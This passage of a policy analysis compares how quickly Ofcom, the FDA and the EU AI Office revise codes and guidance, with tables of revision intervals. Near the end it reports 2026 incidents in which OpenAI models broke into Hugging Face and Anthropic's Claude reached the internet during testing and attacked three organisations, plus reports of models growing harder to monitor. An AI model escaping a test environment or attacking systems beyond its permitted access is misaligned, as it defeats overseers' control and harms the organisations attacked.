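| The same code | September 2026 | November 2026 | 1 month | Riots in 2024 |
| Ofcom, illegal content (search) | March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 months | Intimate image abuse and political pressure |
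| Ofcom, protection of children (services with users' posts) | July 2025 | November 2026 | 15 months | Riots in 2024 |
| EU disinformation code | October 2018 | June 2022 | 3 years 8 months | Critical assessment by the Commission |
| The same code | June 2022 | July 2025 | 3 years | New law (mainly a change of status) |
| EU hate speech code | May 2016 | January 2025 | 8 years 8 months | New law |
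| Australian disinformation code | February 2021 | December 2022 | 1 year 10 months | Scheduled review |

The two amendments were one month apart, but both came from the same consultation, and each took more than 15 months to reach the code. Ofcom shortened the average interval between versions by splitting its package, so the time from proposal to effect is a better guide to how quickly it can revise the code.

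None of the triggers in the table was simply the release of a new technology. Australia's search engine code came closest, but the regulator changed it before the first version took effect. New law is likely to prompt the next British revision too. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom will consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the 48-hour limit for removing intimate images, only months after it added hash matching to them.

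### Are the codes too slow?

Campaigners complained about the first illegal content code before it took effect. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* argued that Ofcom had left known gaps in the code and needed to do more to "future-proof" it. In Computing's *Ofcom publishes first set of new online safety rules*, Andy Burrows, head of the suicide prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, said the code had no measure for social media platforms that targeted illegal suicide and self-harm material. He called it unacceptable to take "a gradualist approach to immediate threats to life". The government later also expressed disappointment with Ofcom's timetable, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023*.

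Events since then support part of Burrows's complaint. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms use automated tools to detect illegal suicide content, among other harms. Its November 2026 decisions on newly identified material focus on child sexual abuse images, and it plans to consult in spring 2027 on detecting a broader range of harms. If that consultation covers suicide content, and the measure takes as long as the intimate-image amendment did, it will take effect in mid-2028, more than three years after the first code.

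Ofcom has good reasons not to adopt such measures based only on an alarming case. The law requires it to assess each code's impact, including on small businesses, and the evidence is often weak. DSIT acknowledged a lack of robust figures on the effects of the intimate-image measure. Detection tools also make mistakes on a large scale, and a false match can lead to a lawful image being removed and the person who posted it being treated as an offender.

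Consultation can reveal such problems. Respondents warned that some databases contain hashes of images that nobody has checked. The final measure requires providers to review content the first time it matches an unchecked hash. In the consultation on self-harm, Samaritans and others explained that people also post about their own experiences to find support or help others recover. Removing those posts could isolate the people the code is supposed to protect.

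These arguments justify a consultation and careful drafting, but not every month of delay. The proposal on intimate images had broad support, and Ofcom decided it half a year early using evidence from the same consultation. Without the fast track, the measure would have waited mainly because Ofcom had packaged it with more difficult ones. The two months between the apparent end of Parliament's 40 days and the issue of the amendment added no evidence or scrutiny.

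More frequent revision would not solve every problem the critics describe. In October 2026 Ofcom reported that most children still saw harmful content online within a four-week period, with no significant improvement in the nine months after the children's duties began. The measures may be too weak, but many companies may also not be applying them fully. In a non-representative Ofcom survey of 125 services, only 59% said they had mostly or fully implemented the Act's requirements.

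## Guidance on medical device software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can change its guidance on medical device software without the ministerial and parliamentary steps that Ofcom must follow for every substantial change to its codes. The FDA still took 18 years to replace its guide to the software documents it expects from companies, and about nine years to replace its first cybersecurity guidance.

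Companies generally need FDA's permission before selling a medical device that poses more than a low risk. Software may be part of a device, such as the program that runs a ventilator, or a device in itself, such as an app that analyses scans. FDA uses guidance to tell companies what evidence to put in their applications. The guidance is not binding, but because these companies need FDA's permission, they face the pressure to comply that Parrillo described.

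### Drafts and final texts

| Subject | Earlier final text | Drafts of the next text | Next final text | Revision interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software documents in applications | 11 May 2005 | 2021 | 14 June 2023 | 18 years 1 month |
| Cybersecurity | 2014 | 2018, 2022 | September 2023 | about 9 years |
| Cybersecurity | September 2023 | March 2024 | 27 June 2025 | 1 year 9 months |
| Cybersecurity | 27 June 2025 | – | 3 February 2026 | 7 months (minor changes) |
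| Clinical decision support | – | 2017, 2019 | 28 September 2022 | – |
| Clinical decision support | 28 September 2022 | – | 6 January 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
| Change plans for AI devices | – | 3 April 2023 | 4 December 2024 | – |
| Change plans for AI devices | 4 December 2024 | – | 18 August 2025 | 8 months |
| AI-enabled device software | – | January 2025 | Still a draft in October 2026 | – |

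Most of the exact dates come from FDA documents such as *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) gives the 2005 date, and *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, gives the 2022 date for decision support. The least certain date is September 2023, which comes from *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*, a web page by the security company Blue Goat Cyber.

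The 2005 guide to software documents lasted longest. Companies using it rated their software at one of three "levels of concern", which determined how much paperwork FDA expected. According to Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), the new version has two documentation levels instead. The old guide predated the iPhone, but the long wait for a revision probably did less harm than might be expected, because companies still had to specify what their software should do, analyse its risks and record its known faults, whether it ran on a hospital computer or a phone. FDA also dealt with mobile apps in a separate document.

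Cybersecurity advice goes out of date sooner because attackers change their methods. FDA issued its first guidance on security in applications to market devices in 2014, and in 2016 it added a companion on devices already in use. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files, hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites WannaCry as one of the events that showed how much security matters to patients. FDA published draft replacements for the 2014 guidance in 2018 and 2022, and the final version in September 2023. The update lag from WannaCry was about six years and four months. It was about three years from a 2020 ransomware attack, also mentioned by FDA, that forced a German hospital to divert patients.

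The next substantive revision took only 21 months. A new law had required the makers of connected devices to give FDA a list of their software components and a plan for dealing with security flaws. 24x7 Magazine's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance* reports that the June 2025 text incorporated the law's requirements and finalised a draft from March 2024.

FDA issued the latest version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, one day after its new rules on manufacturers' quality systems took effect. It used its procedure for minor changes, and the consultancy NSF concluded in *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* that the substantive security requirements had not changed. This revision therefore doesn't count towards the revision interval, but it shows how promptly the agency can act when it knows the date of a change in advance. FDA had set the start date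 of the quality rules two years earlier, whereas it had no advance notice of the WannaCry attack.

### Decision support software

Clinical decision support software helps doctors and nurses choose a diagnosis or treatment, for example by warning that two drugs interact. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some of this software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers no longer needed FDA's permission. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. This condition is hard to meet for AI systems whose reasoning a doctor cannot easily check.

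FDA published drafts of its interpretation in 2017 and 2019 and the final version on 28 September 2022, five years and nine months after the Act. Until then, companies had to decide for themselves, or with the help of a draft, whether their product was still a device.

Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, still objected to the final text, accusing FDA of adding conditions with arguably no basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The agency replaced the text on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger, call this unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) because the changes were more than minor. FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that this revision and another on wellness products would "cut unnecessary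 regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither document mentions AI specifically.

The fast route therefore served software companies that wanted lighter regulation, while doctors and patients who might have preferred the stricter reading had no chance to argue for it before the change took effect. Wagner and colleagues found a similar imbalance in American rules.

FDA can also withdraw guidance without replacing it. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. A table of revision intervals leaves out documents like this one, even though companies can no longer rely on them.

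### How a draft becomes final

FDA divides guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers new interpretations of the law and significant changes of policy. The agency normally publishes a Level 1 document as a draft, announces it in the Federal Register and invites comments. It then reviews the comments, revises the text and publishes a final version. It can skip the draft if it decides that prior comment is not feasible or appropriate. Level 2 covers existing practice and minor changes, and FDA can publish the final text at once. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) identifies the February 2026 update as a Level 2 revision.

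No law sets a deadline for finalising a draft. FDA instead agreed to a target as part of the deal under which device companies pay fees towards reviews of their products. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* explains that the agency aims to act on 80% of device drafts within three years after comments close, and on all of them within five years. The target applies only "as resources permit". Besides finalising a draft, FDA can meet the target by withdrawing it, reopening the comment period or issuing a new draft. The second draft on decision support therefore counts as action on the first, although companies waited another three years for the final text.

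Each year the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), FDA's device centre, publishes an "A-list" of guidance it intends to issue and a "B-list" of guidance it will issue if it has the resources. The centre gives two main reasons for falling short of these plans. It often has to write guidance on urgent problems it did not foresee, and it moves staff from guidance to other work, including the review of new devices. Those reviews have measurable deadlines, so when staff are short it makes sense for managers to put them first and delay guidance.

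FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft covers what companies should submit and how they should manage the software throughout its life. According to NSF's *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026*, it was only on the B-list for the year beginning October 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA has since made finalising it a top priority, on the A-list, for the year to September 2027. By December 2026 the draft was almost two years old, still well within the agency's target.

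### How long finalising takes

In Health Law Advisor (2024), Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents companies that FDA regulates, measured how long the whole agency takes to finalize draft guidance. Using FDA's January 2024 list of 2,108 guidance documents, he calculated the time between each final document and its draft. The average rose from under 20 months to over 60 in about a dozen years from 2011, the year FDA said it had begun to improve its guidance process.

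He also calculated the age of every draft that was still open on 1 February 2024. At least one was more than 30 years old, and many were between four and six years old. FDA's drug centre had by far the longest delays, while the device centre had some of the shortest, averaging about a year and a half.

Thompson discloses that he has an interest in the subject. In 1995 he filed the petition that led FDA to adopt its current procedure for guidance, and he coined its name, "good guidance practices". Nobody paid him for the analysis. Others can check his dates because they come from public databases, but his averages need more care.

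Thompson included only final guidance still in effect in 2024. His figures for 2011 therefore omit documents from that year that FDA had since replaced or withdrawn, which may have taken more or less time to finalise than those that remained. Averaging by the year of finalisation can also make an agency look slower when it clears old drafts. Suppose FDA finalises ten documents each year, each after 12 months. If it also finalises two ten-year-old drafts in one of those years, the average for that year is 30 months, although it handled new drafts as quickly as before. Thompson found that FDA was finalising more documents each year, so clearing old drafts may explain some of the increase in average time. Many old drafts are still open, however, which suggests that this does not explain all of it.

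The figure for the device centre appears to be the average age of its open drafts, not the time needed to finalise them. An average of 1.5 years is compatible with a wait of three years, because a centre that publishes drafts at a steady rate and finalises each after three years will have open drafts that are 1.5 years old on average. The table gives some support to a shorter estimate. FDA finalised the March 2024 cybersecurity draft in 15 months and the draft on change plans for AI in 20 months, but the guidance on decision support took about five years from its first draft.

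### Why companies follow drafts

FDA labels its draft on AI-enabled device software "Not for implementation", and the agency's rules forbid it to put a draft into practice as if it were final. Companies still have good reason to use drafts. A device can take years to develop, and a company has to choose its tests long before it applies to FDA. If the agency has published only a draft on the subject, that draft is the best available evidence of what a reviewer will ask for. A company that ignores it may have to repeat an expensive study.

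Thompson argues that FDA should take a draft off its website when the comment period ends, because collecting comments is the draft's only lawful purpose. He regards leaving it there as strong evidence that the agency wants companies to follow it. A company that follows the draft is acting on ideas that FDA has not yet tested against public criticism.

Removing draft guidance would solve the legal problem but could leave companies knowing less about what FDA expects. Reviewers would still have opinions about what makes a good application, and experienced companies would learn them in meetings with FDA, while newcomers might not. Finalizing guidance quickly would serve both groups better.

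The lag after WannaCry is more than six years if measured to the final text of 2023, but less than two if measured to the 2018 draft. However, a company that followed the 2018 draft had to adjust to a second draft in 2022.

### European guidance and an international standard

In the EU, a group of national regulators publishes guidance on when software counts as a medical device and which risk class it belongs to. The group issued the guidance in October 2019 and revised it five years and eight months later, in June 2025. A company can certify most software in the lowest class itself, but software in any higher class needs an outside assessor. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually above the lowest class. A new example in the guidance can therefore affect whether a company expects to need an assessor,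 even though the regulation hasn't changed.

The international standard IEC 62304 changes more slowly. It sets out the processes for developing and maintaining medical software, from planning and design to testing and fixing faults. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006 and amended it nine years later, in 2015. That gap is consistent with the long lives of the IT standards that Baron and colleagues studied. The standard requires a company to test each part of its program and control each change, but it doesn't specify which programming methods to use. This helps explain why FDA could still accept it in its 2023 guidance, 17 years after it was published.

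A standard on process helps less when the technology changes what companies need to test. A conventional program does what its developers wrote, so they can check it against a list of requirements. An AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, and a company can change that behaviour by retraining the model without rewriting the surrounding program.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining creates a problem for a regulator that approves finished products. A company might be able to improve its model every few months, but it normally has to submit a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which lets a company request approval of future changes when it requests approval of the device.

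The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. As a simplified example, suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer.

1. The company describes the changes it intends to make. It wants to retrain the model on more photographs so that it misses fewer cancers, and to accept pictures from a second type of camera.
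2. It sets out how it will make and test each change. This protocol covers the collection of new data, the retraining, the evaluation of performance and the release of the update. The company might promise, for example, that a new version will find at least 92% of the cancers in a set of photographs kept apart from the training data.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. A model that finds more cancers might also raise more false alarms, so the protocol needs a limit on those too.

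FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. If FDA authorises the device and the plan, the company can later retrain the model, run the agreed tests and release the new version without another application. If the new version finds only 90% of the cancers, the company cannot release it under the plan.

The law firm Ballard Spahr stresses in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the company has to follow the plan exactly, and writes that changes outside the plan need a new submission. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan (PCCP) Guide* is more precise. It explains that such changes fall under FDA's ordinary rules on modifying a device, so a small correction may need no application.

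### From discussion paper to final guidance

FDA first proposed these plans for AI in an April 2019 discussion paper, which included 18 questions for the public. Over the next two and a half years, it held a meeting with patients and workshops on AI in medical imaging and on transparency, and it published an action plan in 2021. In late 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve change plans. FDA issued the draft guidance in April 2023 and the final text in December 2024, five years and eight months after the discussion paper.

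Four of those years passed before FDA published a draft. Thompson's method measures from the draft's publication, so it would cover only the last 20 months, from draft to final text. That period is easy to measure, but in this case it was less than a third of the time FDA spent on the subject.

FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, before it had draft guidance or a specific statute for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency developed its policy by deciding individual cases, which was quick for the companies involved but left others with less information when they designed their own plans.

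The final guidance differed little from the draft. In *Small Change*, an analysis on a law firm's blog, Baumhardt (2025) found the new title the most noteworthy difference because it extended the guidance from machine learning to AI generally. A company that had prepared its plan from the draft would have had little to redo. Twenty months between the draft and the final guidance is a long time for so few changes, although the public comments might have revealed a serious mistake.

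FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It had already published the December text as final, although the law blog National Law Review treats that text as an initial version and the August one as final. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for the same three parts as the December text, so the eight-month interval in the table is weak evidence of rapid substantive revision.

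Similar plans could be useful for devices without AI. In August 2024, FDA published a separate draft for all devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). It put the draft on its A-list of documents to finalise in the year to September 2026. Other countries are following. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, finished a document on change plans for medical software, more than seven years after FDA's discussion paper.

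### Which AI changes a plan can cover

The plans work best for improvements that a company can foresee and measure. Typical examples are retraining a model on new data and adapting it to images from another scanner. The company can make the changes by hand or let the software update itself, as long as the plan explains how. Baumhardt notes that FDA expects a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the company to verify.

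According to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the international document allows a plan to cover only changes that stay within the software's original intended use. The company in the example could train its model to find more skin cancers, but it could not use the plan to start recommending treatments. It also could not simply add that change to the plan, because revising an authorised plan will usually require a new authorisation.

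Preparing a plan also creates extra work for companies, which have to design tests for versions that do not yet exist, and for regulators, which have more to examine in the first application. If a better training method appears a year later, that work may have been wasted, which is the risk Croy saw in providing for correctability in advance.

Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan because many products depend on a foundation model that another company updates on its own schedule. The device maker cannot describe those updates in advance and may not learn exactly what changed afterwards. It could set tests that every new version must pass, or arrange to keep using an old version until it has tested the new one. But a test written for the old version may miss a fault that only the new one has.

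A device can also start to perform worse without anyone deliberately changing it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA's quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative AI device may change continuously or drift without any separate modification. A plan that lists future modifications doesn't deal with these changes by itself, so the company also has to monitor the device in use, for example by having clinicians review a sample of its answers.

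FDA raised these problems in August 2026 in a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options FDA is considering for changes to a device. These range from the manufacturer only documenting a change in its own records to needing FDA's authorisation first, with change plans as one possible method in between. FDA also suggested that foundation model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications.

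The discussion paper also asks whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. This would get new devices to patients sooner, but patients would bear more of the risk while the evidence came in. Lenz observes that the device centre has suggested such a trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

The paper is not even draft guidance. In the announcement from FDA (2026), Michelle Tarver, the centre's director, said that patients and clinicians deserve regulation that "keeps pace with the rapid innovation of digital health technologies". The announcement came almost three years and nine months after the release of ChatGPT. That release is an early starting point for measuring the lag, because ChatGPT was not sold as a medical device, but FDA's own advisers had met to discuss generative AI in devices in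 November 2024. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments on the paper.

The FDA plans to publish draft guidance on generative AI by the end of September 2027. If it publishes the draft that month and then takes 20 months to finalise it, as it did with its guidance on change plans, the final text will appear around May 2029, six and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

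## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The FDA can replace its guidance even if device companies dislike the new text. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, has less freedom to revise the GPAI code, because a company that has signed one version has not agreed to the next.

General-purpose AI models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into products. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of these models must document them and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping criminals carry out large-scale cyber-attacks or escaping human control. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement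 from its expert drafters, who assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The code protects companies less than Ofcom's online safety codes do. One of the drafters published the final text online (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). Its opening objectives state that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence" that a company complies with the Act. Signatories mainly gain a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission says it will focus on whether they keep their commitments. A company that follows an obsolete measure can cite this as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office could still decide that the company has broken the law.

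### Twelve months of drafting

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Around 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, civil society organisations and national governments.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First consultation and drafting | 30 July to 14 November 2024 | 107 |
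| First draft to second | 14 November to 19 December 2024 | 35 |
| Second draft to third | 19 December 2024 to 11 March 2025 | 82 |
| Third draft to final text | 11 March to 10 July 2025 | 121 |
| Assessment by the Commission and the AI Board | 10 July to 1 August 2025 | 22 |

The first and last dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates of the three drafts, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the date of the final text. The AI Board, which took part in the assessment, represents the member states.

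The experts had many comments to read. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 responses to the first consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second.

The timetable slipped in the later rounds. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but it appeared about three weeks later. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the due date for the final text. Comments closed on 30 March, 33 days before the legal deadline, but the experts took 102 days to finish the text. In that time they changed more than the wording, reducing the number of commitments from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final text.

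The drafters finished the code just before the Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* explains that the Commission could impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by then. A revision has no comparable deadline, because the existing code remains in place while people debate changes.

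A full redraft would probably take between nine months and a year. The experts say their work took nine months, from their appointment to publication, and the whole process took 12 months, from the first consultation to the Commission's approval. A lighter revision with one round of comments might take about as long as the last round, which took nearly five months including the assessment.

Starting from an existing text should save time, but the British government took longer to revise its telecoms security code than to write the first version. The next drafters of the GPAI code will also have to deal with companies that have built their procedures around the current one.

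### The rules for updating

Article 56(8) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of the code "as appropriate". It sets no interval between reviews and no deadline for completing a revision.

According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates. It may also facilitate a formal update in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the rules. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary of the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025, mentions updates at least every two years, not reviews. The difference matters because a review can end without any change.

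Companies did not commit to this review cycle when they signed the code. The preamble to the third draft said that signatories recognised the code would be reviewed regularly, but the opening objectives of the final version contain no such clause.

When the AI Office has a new text, it will share it with the signatories and invite them to sign. A company can decline, and can withdraw from the existing code at any time.

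A company that declines the revised code must still comply with the Act. In its answers, the Commission does not say whether a signature on the old version would still count. If the AI Office still accepted the old text, two companies with similar models could follow different versions of the code. If it did not, a company that had signed only the old version would be in the same position as one that had never signed.

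A company that has not signed the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by analyzing the gaps between them and the measures in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. An update to the code could affect even a company that rejects it, because the AI Office could compare the company's measures with the new text. But the company could argue that its own method works equally well, and resolving that dispute would take time.

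Companies could realistically refuse to sign an updated code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the original in 2025, but Meta declined. During the drafting, Slaughter and May reported that several large providers had said they would not sign an earlier version. Such threats give companies influence over the wording, probably most when an update would make the code stricter. The AI Office has reason to listen because it knows less about how companies that don't sign the code comply.

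Because the code applies only to companies that sign it, a new version can also take effect at different times for different companies, and never for those that don't sign. Willing companies could sign quickly. In 2025 the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, three weeks after publication. It accepted that signatories might need longer to carry out every commitment, particularly on cybersecurity, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith in the meantime.

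### What the drafters asked for

The experts expected the code to need changes. In the third draft they added an appendix on updating, which techUK (2025) took as an acknowledgement that the code would have to evolve with the technology. Appendix 2 recommended three mechanisms to the AI Office:

1. **Regular review.** Every two years, the AI Office would encourage a comprehensive review and, where necessary, a revision. It would then assess the new version, and providers could sign it.
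2. **Guidance.** Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance, and the code would take its meaning partly from that guidance. This would bring in new practices and standards for which the experts thought a regular review was "ill-suited".
3. **Emergency updates.** A much faster procedure would deal with an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm. The AI Office would check afterwards whether the update was really necessary.

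The experts had not worked out how emergency updates would operate. They asked for suggestions, including about where to enact them.

Two organisations supported the appendix for different reasons. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft mostly consolidated what companies were already doing, and hoped that updates would strengthen it over time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued in its response, *EU AI Act*, that regular updates would let companies concentrate on immediate risks instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. The two could easily disagree once a review begins, because the institute wanted updates to add requirements and Hugging Face wanted them to make speculative ones unnecessary.

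When the final text appeared in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism alongside it. They again suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, but said these need not be as thorough as the original nine months of work. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but "only in very rare and exceptional cases". They also said the AI Office should give continuing guidance on how to comply as new developments arise.

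The chairs also asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with technical experience of frontier AI. They thought the AI Office had exceptional staff, but too few of them, and that urgent deadlines took up their time, so it was "nobody's job" to study the latest developments and work out what they meant for the Office. They wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

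The Commission committed only to the two-year review. It made guidance and a streamlined process optional, and its published rules for updates include no emergency procedure. Such a procedure is hard to reconcile with a voluntary code, because an update cannot take effect immediately if companies must sign it first. Companies could agree in advance to accept emergency changes, but they might reasonably hesitate to commit to a text they have not seen.

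There is no public sign of a foresight unit, but the AI Office does some of the work that the chairs had in mind. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a survey of technological developments, covering AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board discussed a similar survey two days later. Such surveys could help the Office notice changes sooner, but they will shorten the update lag only if it is willing to start a review early, which its promise of a review "at least" every two years allows.

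The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal interpretation of Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for the measure that most needs clarification. The paper came out more than 15 months after the code. It appears to be a research study, not formal guidance from the AI Office, so companies have less reason to treat it as authoritative.

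### The record to December 2026

By early December 2026, the AI Office had apparently neither amended the code nor opened a review. Uuk's account of the November meetings of the Forum and the Board mentions neither step. The code was then almost 17 months old, which is only a lower bound on its first revision interval (a censored observation). The AI Office was not late by the Commission's own standard, which allows two years from publication, until July 2027.

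EU lawmakers amended the AI Act itself in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the changes postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. This is weak evidence that legislators can act quickly, because moving deadlines is easier than writing rules for a new technology. Still, the case for codes rests on their changing more often than the statutes above them, and here the statute changed first.

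The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, enforcement starts a year later. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expected to use its formal powers when those discussions were not enough.

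Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concluded that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the code by then or found another way to comply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests tested whether companies were complying and whether the AI Office could find out, and they did not depend on any weakness in the code.

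By then the AI Office had more specific problems to investigate. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which had welcomed regular updates to the code. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. At the end of July, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

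In October the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

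According to Uuk's summary, a Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

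The incidents have raised more questions about the reach of the Act than about the wording of the code, whose safety chapter appears broad enough to cover them. Signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release, and they commit to reporting serious incidents over the same period. The code's third draft had already listed cyber offence and loss of control among the main systemic risks.

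The legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but that legal experts have questioned this interpretation. As with Ofcom and private chatbot conversations, the AI Office cannot settle the matter by revising the code.

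The question about monitoring comes closest to testing the code's text. If current methods no longer reveal how a model behaves, a company could faithfully carry out the evaluations in the code and still miss a serious risk. Even then, the text might not need revising, because it also calls for state-of-the-art methods. The study of Commitment 8 was a more modest test of the text, looking for places where companies might not know what to do.

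Campaigners have also focused on enforcement. In an open letter, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities. They asked EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code fully. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk's summary of the letter includes no request for a new version of the code.

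Even the emergency procedure the chairs proposed would probably not have applied to these incidents. The attacks were serious, but there is no indication that they posed an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm.

### The lag under a two-year cycle

The two-year cycle and the drafting history allow a rough estimate of the update lag. If a review starts every 24 months, the lag averages 12 months plus the time the process takes, and is at most 24 months plus that time.

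| Process time | Basis | Mean lag | Maximum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Last drafting round and assessment | 17 months | 29 months |
| 9 months | The experts' own estimate of their work | 21 months | 33 months |
| 12 months | First consultation to approval | 24 months | 36 months |

The incidents disclosed in July 2026 are very close to the average case, because they became public about a year after the code's publication and a year before the first review is due. If the AI Office decides that they require new measures but waits until July 2027 to start the review, the new text would be ready between December 2027 and July 2028, 17 to 24 months after the disclosures.

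An early review would produce a revised code considerably sooner. If the AI Office had started one in October 2026, when it questioned the two companies, the new version would be ready by October 2027 even if redrafting took 12 months.

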